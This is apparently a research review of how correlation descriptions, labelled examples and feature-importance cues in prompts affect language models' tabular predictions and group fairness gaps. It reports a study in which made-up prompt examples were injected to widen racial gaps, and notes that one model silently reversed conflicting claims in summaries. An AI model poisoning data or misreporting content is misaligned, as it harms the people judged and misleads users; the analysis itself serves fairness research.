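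The study doesn't show that a written sentence would have the same effect as its eighty examples. A sentence states the pattern once instead of repeating it many times, but it can give the exact rate, so the model doesn't have to work it out. The main prompts also told the models to mirror the patterns in the examples, which a normal prediction prompt would not do. The researchers tested whether this instruction mattered on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants in Florida will reoffend. Two models still copied skewed patterns when the prompt did not ask them to.

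In a second experiment, Recasens and colleagues replaced some of the language model's examples with made-up records linking one group to an outcome, then trained a conventional model on the generated data and tested it on real people. When 60% of Mistral-7B's examples were made up, the gap between African-American and other defendants in the final COMPAS predictions grew from 5 to 35 points. The F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.55, so a user who checked only that score would have seen no problem. The predictions did not always change this much. On the Adult dataset, the gap for Mixtral was slightly smaller with 60% made-up examples than with none.

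In a separate comparison on COMPAS, removing race from the final model reduced the effect of the made-up examples, but they still widened the gap slightly. This fits the proxy formula, since the examples also set features such as age and prior offences for the targeted group.

Made-up patterns can also narrow a gap. On the diabetes data, the false examples linked people aged 21 to 30 to the disease. The gap between age groups in Granite-8B's generated records shrank from 21 points to 3, probably because diabetes is actually more common in older people. A description that narrows a gap is therefore not necessarily more accurate or fairer.

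Gregio, Pons and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries*, included examples in prompts for predictions about individuals, which is closer to the situation in question. They asked Llama 3 8B whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend, using eight prompts with four examples each. The gaps between African-American and white defendants increased with a prompt whose examples linked African-American defendants to reoffending. The prompts also differed in other ways, so that link may not explain the whole increase.

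### Group rates that the model already knows

Models can also apply group rates that they supply themselves. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a scenario about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor, then estimated again after they were told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated how many male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji used these answers to calculate what the second estimate should have been under Bayes' rule.

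Both models came close to the correct result, but the clue was so strong that this is weak evidence about ordinary predictions. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery, so the person who had performed it had to be the doctor, whatever their sex. An occupation or a credit history is much weaker evidence, so the group rate would matter more in predictions based on those. The order of the questions also affected the answers. Claude was 100% certain in all 210 sessions when it estimated the surgery rates first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

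In later experiments, Vitali and Banaji found that the same models judged a person harshly for reasoning this way. A model might therefore use a group rate when answering one prompt but reject it when another prompt makes the question sound moral.

Only one result involves a written statement about group outcomes. Cherepanova and colleagues used a fairness instruction that mentioned women's lower median incomes. The parity ratio was 0.87 with that instruction and 0.88 with the default prompt, but the rest of the instruction could have hidden any effect of the remark. It is therefore plausible, but not demonstrated, that models apply a written group rate as readily as one shown in examples.

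### Proxies, stereotypes and strictness

The proxy formula shows what happens if a model gives a feature more weight, but not whether a sentence about the feature makes a language model do so, or by how much. The housing audit by Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou is a related test, but it used an importance cue. It is still a conjecture that ordinary descriptions make models reweight features.

Triggering a stereotype is a different process from reweighting, although both could widen the same gap. If a description only gives marriage more weight, a married woman and a married man with otherwise identical records gain equally, and the gap widens because fewer of the women are married. If it triggers a stereotype, the model might treat the man as the main earner and the woman as working less, so he would gain more than she does. Comparing two such records with and without the description would help separate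 the two effects.

There is good evidence that models respond to indirect signs of a person's group. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested how signs of identity in a user's writing affect models' answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms. They also recommended lower salaries for non-white applicants than for white applicants, but higher salaries for women than for men. Sharma cites a similar result from Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models gave speakers of African American English worse outcomes because of their dialect alone.

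None of these findings involved a description of a correlation. They show that a model can pick up a person's group and respond to it without being told to. The claim that a sentence about marriage or working hours would make it do so more is conjecture.

A shift in strictness is the least direct of the four routes. Suppose a model selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and a description lowers everyone's score by 0.10. If 10% of A and 20% of B were less than 0.10 above the cut-off, the selection rates fall to 40% and 10%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 30. If instead 20% of A and 10% of B were that close, the rates fall to 30% and 20%, and the gap shrinks to 10 points. The gap in average score stays the same in both cases because everyone loses the same amount.

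A sentence about the overall rate could plausibly cause such a shift, because the models that Ren and colleagues tested often got that rate wrong. But the sentence's effect on gaps between groups is also conjecture.

### Descriptions based on biased records

A description of a dataset can repeat bias in the outcomes recorded there. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, recounts how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applications using its past admissions decisions. Those decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. A summary of the same files written for a language model could have accurately described which applicants tended to succeed, but that description would have been just as biased.

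The choice of outcome can cause similar problems. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as someone who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average and are therefore late more often, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better. A description such as "good employees tend to live nearby" would increase that disadvantage by pointing the model to distance from work, a proxy for immigrant background.

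Ceccon and colleagues tested how such problems combine by deliberately adding errors to training data for conventional and image models. They changed some positive outcomes in the disadvantaged group to negative ones, removed members of that group, or made the group easier to identify from other features. Underrepresentation was less harmful than people often assume, but biased outcomes combined with proxies could be far worse. They did not test language model prompts, but a description that draws on biased outcomes and highlights a proxy would combine the same two problems.

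### How the law treats explicit and indirect use

Discrimination law generally distinguishes between basing a decision on group membership and applying a neutral rule that affects groups unequally. In the United States, Sharma explains, the first is called disparate treatment and covers decisions based on a protected attribute or a proxy for it. The second is called disparate impact. The corresponding European terms are direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule can often be defended if it serves a legitimate need, such as predicting whether borrowers will repay, but explicitly using a protected attribute is usually much harder to justify.

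A group-outcome statement about a protected group would usually raise the question of explicit use. A feature-outcome statement would more often raise one of unequal effects, although someone could also argue that the feature is a proxy. The same words can raise either question, depending on the decision. In a US loan prompt, "married with a spouse" refers directly to a protected attribute, because credit rules cover marital status. The main federal law on employment discrimination does not list marital status, so a challenge under that law to the same phrase in a hiring prompt would probably focus on its effect on women.

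This distinction has mattered more in US credit since the effects test was removed in 2026. A borrower who can show only that a prompt produced unequal results has a weaker case than one who can show that the lender used a protected attribute. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination laws cover only listed characteristics, so a description that harms people who live far from work may be lawful unless it also disadvantages a protected group.

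Explicit use of race or sex is often hard to prove. A person who is refused a loan usually can't see how an AI system reached its decision, and reliance on these traits can't be read directly from a trained model's weights. But a prompt is text that a company can store and a court may be able to examine. If it contains the sentence "30% of group A repay and 20% of group B", it shows that the lender gave the model group rates to use in decisions about individuals.

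The sentence would not prove that any decision changed. The lender could argue that the model ignored it, but would need to compare predictions with and without it to support that claim. Leaving such a sentence out does not prove that sex had no effect on the decisions, since the record may still reveal the applicant's sex.

A lender that generates its descriptions automatically could end up with a sentence linking a demographic group to an outcome that nobody decided to include, like the one about disability in the health insurance prompt. The lender would still have to explain why the sentence was there.

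## The case that the model's prior beliefs outweigh the description

On the third view, a language model has already learned from its training text how education relates to income and which jobs women and men tend to hold. A few sentences in a prompt do little to change these associations, so anyone worried about unequal predictions should look for the cause in the model.

A description could fail to change predictions for two reasons. It might repeat a correlation that the model's prior beliefs already include, such as that high earners tend to have degrees, or it might contradict those beliefs and they might outweigh it. If most descriptions are redundant, a surprising one could still have a large effect. Only a description that conflicts with the model's prior beliefs can distinguish between the two explanations.

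### What models already assume

*LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) tested how much a language model can work out from column names alone. The researchers gave the model the name of a feature, such as blood pressure, and an outcome, such as heart failure, and asked for an importance score between 0 and 1, without giving it any records. They then trained conventional models on the highest-scoring features and compared them with models trained on features that standard statistical tools had picked from the data.

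GPT-4's choices worked about as well as those of the standard tools on 14 small datasets. Four of the datasets appeared after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. GPT-4 also did well on restricted hospital records with about 3,000 features. Smaller models were less reliable. Llama-2 7B chose well on a YouTube dataset but little better than chance on a basketball one.

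A description of a familiar subject may therefore repeat what is already in a strong model's prior beliefs. But an importance score does not give the direction or size of a correlation. A model could rate marriage as important for predicting income without being able to estimate how many married people have a high income. Jeong and colleagues warn that their method may fail when the correlations in a dataset differ from those its column names suggest, which is when a description would be most informative.

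Models also make assumptions about groups. Vitali and Banaji asked for the probability that the man in a scenario was the pilot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 93% on average and GPT-4o 87%, compared with about 77% for human participants. A group-outcome statement about pilots would have to compete with an estimate the model already makes with some confidence.

### What models predict without a description

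*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested how well 17 models could predict whether people in a 2018 US census survey earned more than $50,000. The prompts listed ten features, including sex and race, but didn't describe any correlations or include labelled examples. All models with at least 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) ranked people better than a simple regression trained on 1.5 million records. The best had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.79 for the regression and 0.90 for XGBoost.

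The models' probabilities were much worse than their rankings. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance have the outcome. When the models chose between two answers, their average calibration error ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for the regression. Asking for a numerical probability instead cut GPT-4o mini's error from 0.24 to 0.05. The model's training was the same in both cases, so its predictions also depended on the form of the question.

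Calibration also differed by race. The instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B scored Black people an average of 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. The other models had smaller differences, and some versions without instruction tuning favoured Black people.

These gaps may not come from beliefs about race. On average, shuffling the race column affected the models' rankings less than shuffling any other column. Cruz and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes models overconfident, pushing scores towards 0 or 1. This overstates the chances that likely high earners have high incomes, which benefits groups with more of them. If they are right, the gaps still come from the model, but more from its overconfidence than from a stereotype.

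Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) found a much larger gap in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*. They asked GPT-3.5 to predict income from Adult records, again with no description. The prompt contained no examples, 50 examples with correct labels, or the same 50 with the labels flipped.

| Examples in the prompt | Gap in selection rates | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
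|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 points | 36% | 84% | 90% | 74% |
| 50 with correct labels | 26 points | 43% | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| 50 with flipped labels | 15 points | 80% | 76% | 68% | 61% |

Without examples, GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes for 6.5% of women and 46.4% of men. The actual rates are about 11% and 31%, so the predicted gap was roughly twice the real one. The gap in true positive rates was 48 points, four times that of a small neural network trained on the data. Removing sex from the records narrowed the gap in predicted high-income rates to 29 points, which is still wider than the real gap.

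This is good evidence that a model can produce a large gap without any description. It also means an accurate group-outcome statement could narrow the gap. If GPT-3.5 adopted the true rates, its selection gap would fall from 40 points to 20. If it moved halfway towards them, it would select about 9% of women and 39% of men, a gap of 30 points. In a model that started with equal rates for both sexes, the same statement would create a gap. Liu and colleagues did not try such a statement, but they found that correctly labelled examples narrowed the gap. Retraining GPT-3.5 on the full training set narrowed it further, to 7 points in true positive rates.

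### Flipping a written description

Slack and Singh tested whether models follow a written description that conflicts with what they would otherwise predict. They took the average records behind their prototype descriptions, permuted the class labels and generated new descriptions. For example, a permuted description of income would present high earners as clerical workers who left education after high school.

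The test used six datasets, which did not include Income. Three were for diagnosing Boerhaave syndrome (a tear in the oesophagus), epiglottitis and bronchiectasis. The others were breast cancer, heart disease and wine. Each dataset had ten flipped descriptions. Flan-T5 and Tk-Instruct, each with 11 billion parameters, classified the same records with the original and the flipped descriptions, without labelled examples.

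The median share of predictions that stayed the same was 52% for Flan-T5 and 49% for Tk-Instruct. Slack and Singh called this surprising and concluded that the models may rely too much on biases from training instead of adapting to the description.

Whether 50% supports that conclusion depends on what other kinds of behaviour would produce. In a task with two classes, flipping the description swaps the two labels, which gives the following results:

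| What the model does | Predictions that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Follows both descriptions for every record | 0% |
| Ignores both descriptions for every record | 100% |
| Guesses at random each time, with equal chances | 50% |
| Follows them for half the records and ignores them for the rest | 50% |

More generally, suppose that a model follows the descriptions for a share F of the records, ignores them for a share I, and guesses for the remainder. Half of the guesses will match by chance, so:

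share unchanged = I + (1 − F − I) / 2 = 1/2 + (I − F) / 2

A result of 50% therefore means that I and F are equal, but it doesn't determine how large they are. The model might follow the description for half the records, a tenth of them, or none. Flan-T5's 52% would mean that it ignored the descriptions 4 percentage points more often than it followed them, and Tk-Instruct's 49% would mean that it followed them 2 points more often than it ignored them.

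The test rules out full compliance. It also contradicts the strongest form of the third view, because about half of the predictions changed. The unchanged share would have to be well above 50% to show that prior beliefs outweighed the description.

Even this reading is approximate, because some predictions would stay the same by chance. A model that guessed at random, answering "no" 80% of the time under both descriptions, would repeat its answer for 68% of the records (0.8² + 0.2²). Wine has more than two classes, and guessing among three equally likely classes would leave only 33% unchanged. A useful control would compare two wordings of the original description. If rewording alone changed 45% of the predictions, the flipped meaning would have added very little, but if it changed 5%, most of the effect would come from the meaning.

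Comparing an original description with a flipped one doesn't show how the model would predict without a description. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examines this problem in an earlier test of column names. On German credit data, a model scored 0.09 higher with the correct names than with altered ones, but 0.13 lower than with the values alone. The correct names looked useful only because the altered names were worse. Removing the names also removed the surrounding sentences, so the values-only prompt was an imperfect baseline. In TABLET, however, the original descriptions improved accuracy over prompts without them.

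Repeating the flipped test on a current model would require less familiar data. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised many of the labels in a well-known wine dataset, as well as the breast cancer labels. A model that remembered the answers might keep giving them when the description was flipped, which would look like a strong belief about how features relate to the outcome.

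### Flipping the labels on examples

The flipped condition in Liu and colleagues' experiment used labelled examples, so it is only indirect evidence about descriptions. It cut the gap in true positive rates from 48 points without examples to 4, but accuracy fell sharply. The researchers treat the smaller gap as further evidence that the bias comes from the model itself.

Another explanation is that the gap may have narrowed largely because GPT-3.5 became more likely to answer "yes" for everyone. If it had fully learned the flipped pattern, it would have answered "no" for most high earners, and the true positive rates would have dropped. Instead, the rate for women rose from 36% to 80%. About a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income, so about three quarters of the flipped examples would have been labelled as high earners, and GPT-3.5 probably learned that "yes" was the usual answer.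 The accuracy figures imply that it also answered "yes" for about a third of low-earning women and nearly half of low-earning men.

Examples in the prompt also changed a strong default in GPT-3.5's predictions on the German credit data. Without examples, the model predicted good credit for about 98% of both women and men, and its accuracy was close to guessing. With 50 correctly labelled examples, it predicted good credit for only 35% of women and 34% of men, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. The study covers only one model, with one type of prompt in each experiment.

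Studies of text classification give mixed results on whether models can learn flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small models examples of positive and negative reviews with the labels swapped. The models' predictions matched the swapped labels 51.6% of the time on one dataset and 52.6% on another. These figures are as hard to interpret as the TABLET result. The paper also reports that no prediction matched both the true and the swapped label, but none could have, because the two labels are always opposite.

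By contrast, all the models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned flipped labels from examples, including one with only 1.2 billion parameters. The number of examples may explain some of the disagreement. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned to flip labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. A written description usually states a pattern only once, so it may do less to change an existing belief.

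### Whether newer models override their beliefs

One objection is that Flan-T5, Tk-Instruct and GPT-3.5 are old, and that later models follow instructions much better. *Absurd World* (2026) provides the best support for this. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues asked 14 models who had won a penalty shoot-out under altered rules. In one version a team scored by missing the net, and in another the lowest score won. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got every match right without examples. The other models averaged around 90%, and made more mistakes when the prompt also swapped the roles of the ball and the net.

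A clear rule can therefore override a familiar pattern. But the rule in a shoot-out completely determines the result, while a sentence such as "high earners tend to have degrees" describes only a tendency. The model's prediction for a person still depends on how much weight it gives a degree alongside age, occupation and hours.

Models do worse when they have to combine a surprising statement with what they already know. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking by giving them a premise and then a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. One premise was that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. Accuracy was at least 90% when the premise agreed with common knowledge, between 60% and 75% when it added something new, and about 50% when it contradicted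 common knowledge. The paper describes answers that moved back and forth between the premise and the stored fact, so, as in TABLET, 50% does not mean that the models always ignored the prompt.

Other work finds similar problems with simpler instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that models often use bullet points after a user forbids them. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) studies small models whose instructions conflict with the usual goal of a familiar task, and cites earlier cases of models choosing the correct option when told not to. However, these are failures to obey a command, whereas a correlation description is information for the model to weigh.

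Larger models are not always more faithful to the text they are given. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents that were alike except that one made a claim the models accepted and the other made a conflicting claim. Some of the claims concerned social bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported about 99% of the claims it accepted but only 67% of the conflicting ones. The gap was 7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for Llama 3.1 70B. Asking the 70B model to reason first widened its gap to 41 points, whereas reasoning models had done best in the shoot-outs.

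On safety-related and socially sensitive documents, Claude refused to summarise 47% of the conflicting versions, while Tulu-3 70B, after training on preferred and rejected answers, reversed the claim in 47% of them without indicating the change. On subjects where the models had no firm belief, such as open scientific questions, they nearly always reported both versions faithfully when asked for a direct summary.

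These results do not show how models treat correlation descriptions, because a model that distorts a claim in a summary might still use it in a prediction. If the pattern in the summaries carried over to predictions, a statement about race or sex that conflicts with models' prior beliefs would affect their predictions less than a statement about an unfamiliar feature. The same statement could then have a different effect if a lender switched models.

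## Does emphasising a predictive feature widen gaps between groups?

The three views lead to different predictions about what happens when a prompt states that one feature matters most. If the model uses the statement as evidence, accuracy should rise, and the gap between groups should change only as far as the data justify. If the statement gives a proxy more weight, the gap should widen when the feature is more common in the group that is already ahead. If the model's priors dominate, neither accuracy nor the gap should change much.

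The closest published test seems to be the housing audit that Lee and colleagues released in April 2026. They told the model that clients' best housing placement before 2019 was important, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effects of describing correlations.

### The housing audit

The 471 clients were homeless people in contact with a nonprofit's street outreach workers between 2019 and 2021. The models had to predict the best housing each client reached by 2021, on a four-level scale:

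- 0: still on the streets
- 1: another temporary placement, such as a hospital
- 2: a shelter or transitional housing
- 3: permanent supportive housing

*Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025), which studies the same clients, lists 16 features for each, including gender, race, age, earlier contacts with outreach workers and the best placement before 2019. Some of the audit's prompts included a language model's summary of the workers' notes alongside the record.

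Lee and colleagues used 75% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 15% for testing. They tried the cue on a 17-billion-parameter Llama model, which made zero-shot predictions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which they had fine-tuned (trained further) on clients whose outcomes they knew. They report no cue results for the larger model without fine-tuning, so the audit can't separate the effects of size and fine-tuning.

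With four outcomes, each level has its own true positive rate. For level 2, for example, it is the share of clients who actually reached a shelter or transitional housing and for whom the model predicted level 2. The audit compares each group's rate with the rate for all clients:

gap for one group and one outcome = | rate in the group − rate among everyone |

The mean gap averages this over the outcomes, and the maximum gap is the largest value. The groups were men and women, and white, Black and other clients. This table shows each figure without the cue and then with it:

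| Setting | Accuracy | Mean gap | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17B, zero-shot | 0.331 → 0.615 | 0.028 → 0.042 | 0.088 → 0.141 |
| 17B, zero-shot, with summaries | 0.470 → 0.597 | 0.044 → 0.032 | 0.125 → 0.155 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 0.702 → 0.697 | 0.071 → 0.042 | 0.209 → 0.157 |
| 70B, fine-tuned, with summaries | 0.686 → 0.686 | 0.021 → 0.060 | 0.097 → 0.470 |

The accuracy results fit the first view well. The cue nearly doubled the zero-shot model's accuracy on records alone, matching a random forest trained on the same kind of records (0.612). It did not improve the accuracy of the fine-tuned model, which had presumably learned from its training data how much past placement mattered.

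The gaps follow no such pattern. The mean gap widened in two settings and narrowed in two, while the maximum gap widened in three. Using summaries of the notes reversed the cue's effect on the mean gap in both models, so that it narrowed the smaller model's gap and widened the larger model's.

The researchers also added up to ten more features to the cue, in order of importance, using the smaller model with summaries. Across these ten versions, the mean gap ranged from 0.036 to 0.051, compared with 0.032 for the single-feature cue and 0.044 for no cue. The maximum gap ranged from 0.151 to 0.170, always above the 0.125 without a cue. Emphasising more features did not reliably narrow the gaps. The longest version covered eleven of the 16 features, so it did little to single out any of them, and the list may have included race or gender.

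### Does past placement carry historical inequality?

Lee and colleagues attribute the wider gap in the first row of the table to historically unequal access to housing. They argue that this inequality makes past placement correlate with race or gender, even though it is not a protected attribute. Emphasising past placement would then improve accuracy while reinforcing the inequality.

Emphasising past placement could widen the gap between men and women because the model might simply repeat it as the prediction, since past placement and the outcome use the same four levels. Suppose 10 men and 10 women end up in a shelter, and seven of the men and four of the women had been in one before. Repeating past placement would correctly predict the outcome for 70% of the men and 40% of the women. This explanation requires past placement to differ between men and women who later had the same outcome.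 A correlation between past placement and gender across all clients would not be enough.

The audit reports neither of these correlations. Other evidence is weak and does not clearly indicate that women are worse off. *Forced Displacement of People Experiencing Homelessness* (2026) followed people after the authorities cleared their encampments. It estimated that clients who did not identify as male were 46% more likely than men to enter a shelter and 76% more likely to obtain housing. Both estimates were so uncertain that they were also consistent with no difference, or even a large difference in men's favour.

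The audit's other fairness measure provides a partial test of the historical explanation. It compares how often the model predicts each level for each group, regardless of the actual outcome. If past placement differed by group and the model began to rely on it, these shares should have moved apart. The zero-shot model without summaries changed at least 28% of its predictions, since accuracy rose by that much, but the mean difference between groups' shares rose only from 0.025 to 0.029, and the maximum fell from 0.094 to 0.093. This gives the historical explanation little support but doesn't rule it out, because true positive rates can diverge while the shares of predictions stay similar.

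The small increase in the mean gap also has a less troubling explanation. Without the cue, the zero-shot models tended to predict level 2. A model that predicted level 2 for everyone would have a true positive rate of 1 for that level and 0 for the others in every group, so all its gaps would be zero, but it would be useless for deciding who needs help. Once a cue makes such a model distinguish between clients, some gap is almost certain to appear, even if past placement is unrelated to race or gender.

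For the other settings, the researchers suggest that the cue helped the smaller model find the important information among noisy summaries, and that it disturbed a balance the larger model had learned in training. Both explanations are possible, but we would also expect to need a separate explanation for each result if the differences were mostly chance.

### How few people can move the maximum gap

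Fifteen percent of 471 is about 71 test clients. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, so around 14 of the 71 would be women. An even split across four outcomes would put three or four women in each, and the less common outcomes would have fewer. The audit describes the racial groups as more even in size. If each had about 24 test clients, an even split would put six in each outcome.

Suppose 15 test clients reached a shelter, 12 men and three women, and the model was right about eight of the men and two of the women. The rate is 0.67 for women and for everyone, so there is no gap. The cue then changes some of the women's predictions from right to wrong:

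| Women's predictions that change | Rate among women | Rate among everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 = 0.67 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0 |
| One | 1/3 = 0.33 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Two | 0/3 = 0 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 0.53 |

The audit's most striking result is the rise in the maximum gap from 0.097 to 0.470, an increase of 0.373. Changed predictions for one or two women could account for all of it. If only two of ten clients with a given outcome were women, a single changed prediction could move the gap by 0.40. Accuracy in that setting was 0.686 with and without the cue, which is consistent with a few changed predictions that cancelled out.

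Large gaps can also appear by chance when a model treats groups equally. Suppose its true positive rate is 0.60 for both women and men. In a sample of three women, it would get all three wrong 6% of the time and all three right 22% of the time, so the measured rate would be at least 0.40 away from the real one in 28% of tests. The maximum gap is the largest of up to 20 comparisons, from five groups and four outcomes.

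These estimates depend on the size of the test set, which is uncertain. The accuracies of 0.702 and 0.697 differ by 0.005, but one client in 71 changes accuracy by 0.014, so the two figures can't both come from single runs on 71 clients. The researchers may have averaged several runs or tested on more clients. Averaging would smooth out randomness in the model's answers, but if the same clients appeared in every run, the results would still depend on the same few women. Testing on all 471 clients would include about 94 women, but most of them would have been in the fine-tuned model's training data.

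The maximum gap also has no sign, so an increase to 0.470 could mean that the model became much worse or much better at predicting one outcome for one group. It does not show which group was affected, so it is not evidence that the cue harmed women or Black clients in particular.

### Adding a feature and emphasising it

The audit's accuracy results raise another problem, because a sentence about past placement could improve predictions either by giving the model new information or by drawing attention to information it already had. Adding a feature gives the model a new value for each person, so it can distinguish between people whose records previously looked the same. Emphasising a feature can only change how the model uses the existing records. In the proxy formula, adding a feature introduces a new term, while emphasis changes the weight on an existing one.

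Separating the two effects takes three prompts:

effect of adding the feature = gap with the value − gap without the value

effect of emphasis = gap with the value and the cue − gap with the value alone

Lee and colleagues list past placement among the features in each client's record, and describe turning that record into the prompt. If both prompts included past placement, the comparison measures the effect of emphasis alone. But they attribute the jump in accuracy to "explicitly including the most important feature", which could mean that the base prompt left it out. The comparison would then mix the effect of emphasis with that of new information. They do not print either prompt, but their description of the records makes the first reading likelier.

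The prompt in *Optimal Causal Annotations* already links a feature to the outcome by stating that earlier successful placements promote stable housing and that a lack of them hinders it. If the audit started from this prompt, the cue only repeated and strengthened that statement.

The same prompt also describes the four levels differently from the dataset. The dataset records shelters and transitional housing as level 2, but the prompt puts emergency shelters at level 0 and transitional housing at level 1. A model that followed the prompt could therefore predict the right type of housing and still give the wrong number. Past placement uses the dataset's numbering, so emphasising it might have made that numbering clearer to the model. Nothing confirms that the audit used this prompt, but if it did, accuracy may have risen because the answer scale was clearer rather than because the model got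 better at predicting who gets housing.

A prompt can also emphasise a feature without supplying its values. In *Talking Trees* (2025), a language model had to build a decision tree for predicting diabetes from data that lacked glucose measurements. The prompt told the model that glucose was very important and that the tree could use it for later patients. To include glucose, the model would have to choose a cut-off from its general medical knowledge. That is feasible for glucose, but a model would have much less to draw on for a local measure, such as one charity's record of past placements. This part of the study concerned accuracy and did not compare groups.

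### Extra information in a lending simulation

An older experiment shows more directly how sentences with no information about an individual can change group outcomes. In *Understanding Behaviour of Large Language Models for Short-term and Long-term Fairness Scenarios*, Chafekar, Hussain and Cheong (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as loan officers in a simulated bank. Applicants from two groups arrived one at a time over 500 steps. The model received each applicant's credit score and group, then approved or denied the loan. Group 2 started with lower scores.

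The researchers added to the prompt in stages, and each version kept the earlier additions. In this table, recall means the true positive rate, which here is the share of applicants able to repay who got a loan.

| Latest addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 profit rate | GPT-3.5 recall, groups 1 and 2 | GPT-4 profit rate | GPT-4 recall, groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score and group only) | 0.006 | 0.311, 0.314 | 0.022 | 0.034, 0.081 |
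| Lowest and highest possible score | 0.066 | 0.532, 0.626 | 0.236 | 0.839, 0.699 |
| The aim of maximising profit | 0.124 | 0.599, 0.615 | 0.194 | 0.551, 0.883 |
| Default rates of both groups | 0.048 | 0.568, 0.429 | 0.140 | 0.786, 0.679 |

Chafekar and colleagues conclude that extra information about the environment did not improve the final distribution of credit scores, while "extra features" raised the profit rate by 6.4 points over a conventional classifier. But none of the additions is a new feature of the applicant. The highest profit came from GPT-4 after the prompt stated that scores run from 0 to 6. Without that range, a model can't tell whether a score of 4 is good, and GPT-4 had rejected almost every applicant. This makes it more plausible that a clearer scale could also have produced much of the accuracy gain in the housing audit.

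The last row is the most relevant to correlation descriptions, because the default rates are a group-outcome statement in words. Adding them lowered group 2's recall by 0.186 in GPT-3.5 and by 0.204 in GPT-4. Group 1's recall fell slightly in GPT-3.5 and rose by 0.235 in GPT-4. Both models went from favouring group 2 to favouring group 1:

| Model | Recall gap before (group 1 − group 2) | Recall gap after |
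|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.016 | 0.139 |
| GPT-4 | −0.332 | 0.107 |

The absolute gap grew in GPT-3.5 and shrank in GPT-4, although the sentence moved both models in the same direction. This shared shift is the best available evidence that stating a group rate in the prompt can lower a model's estimates for the group with the worse record, as the second view predicts.

Profit also fell in both models, as expected if repayment in the simulation depends only on the credit score and the group rates led the models to count the same difference twice. On the third view, a few words should have had little effect, which was not the case here. But the groups were called only 1 and 2, so the models had no prior associations with them that could have counteracted the stated rates.

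The experiment has important limits. The paper reports a single set of results for each prompt, with no margin of error. If the groups were equal in size and half the applicants could repay, each recall figure would be based on about 125 people, and drops of around 0.2 would be larger than chance usually produces. But each decision in the simulation affects later credit scores and default rates, so the applicants soon differ between prompts, and the group rates in the prompt keep changing. Those differences, rather than the sentence, could explain part of the change in recall. Both models are also several generations old.

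A separate test in the same paper, using German credit records, changed the value of a feature instead of emphasising it. Changing applicants' credit histories to "delay in paying off in the past" raised GPT-4's refusals from 39.9% to 89.5%, and changing them to "critical account" raised GPT-3.5's from 38.8% to 75.8%. A cue about a feature can change a model's predictions less when the model already relies on that feature this heavily, and could have a much larger effect when the model tends to overlook it.

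Asking a model which features it relies on gives only a rough answer. The researchers compared the models' lists of important features with decision trees fitted to their answers. The top feature matched for both models, but only half the features at the next level did.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Newer prompts do not necessarily make the effect of a description easier to isolate. *Prompt Fairness* (2025), for example, uses an income prompt that combines background on the dataset, general socioeconomic patterns and an instruction to treat gender and race as inaccessible. A comparison with a plain prompt would measure all three at once. To isolate emphasis, a study would need to run the same people through prompts that differ in one respect at a time. For the housing task, they could look like this:

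| Prompt | Past placement in the record | Extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No value | No | None |
| Plain | Yes | None |
| Cue | Yes | Past placement is the most predictive feature. |
| Decoy | Yes | The date of first contact is the most predictive feature. |
| Direction | Yes | Clients with better past placements tend to reach better housing. |

Comparing "plain" with "no value" measures the effect of the feature itself, and comparing "cue" with "plain" measures the effect of emphasising it. The decoy shows whether any sentence of this kind would have had a similar effect, assuming that the date of first contact predicts little. The last prompt states how the feature relates to the outcome, so comparing it with the cue would show what stating a direction adds. All five prompts should define the answer levels exactly as the dataset does.

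The choice of feature matters as much as the wording. A study could emphasise one feature that is much more common in one group, such as marriage among men in the Adult census records, and another that predicts the outcome about as well but is equally common in both groups. If proxies cause the problem, only emphasising the first feature should widen the gap in average predictions. That result alone would not show which of the first two views is right, because the gap would also widen if the model had given marriage too little weight and the prompt corrected this. The study would also have to check whether predictions for married women and married men moved closer to their actual rates of high income.

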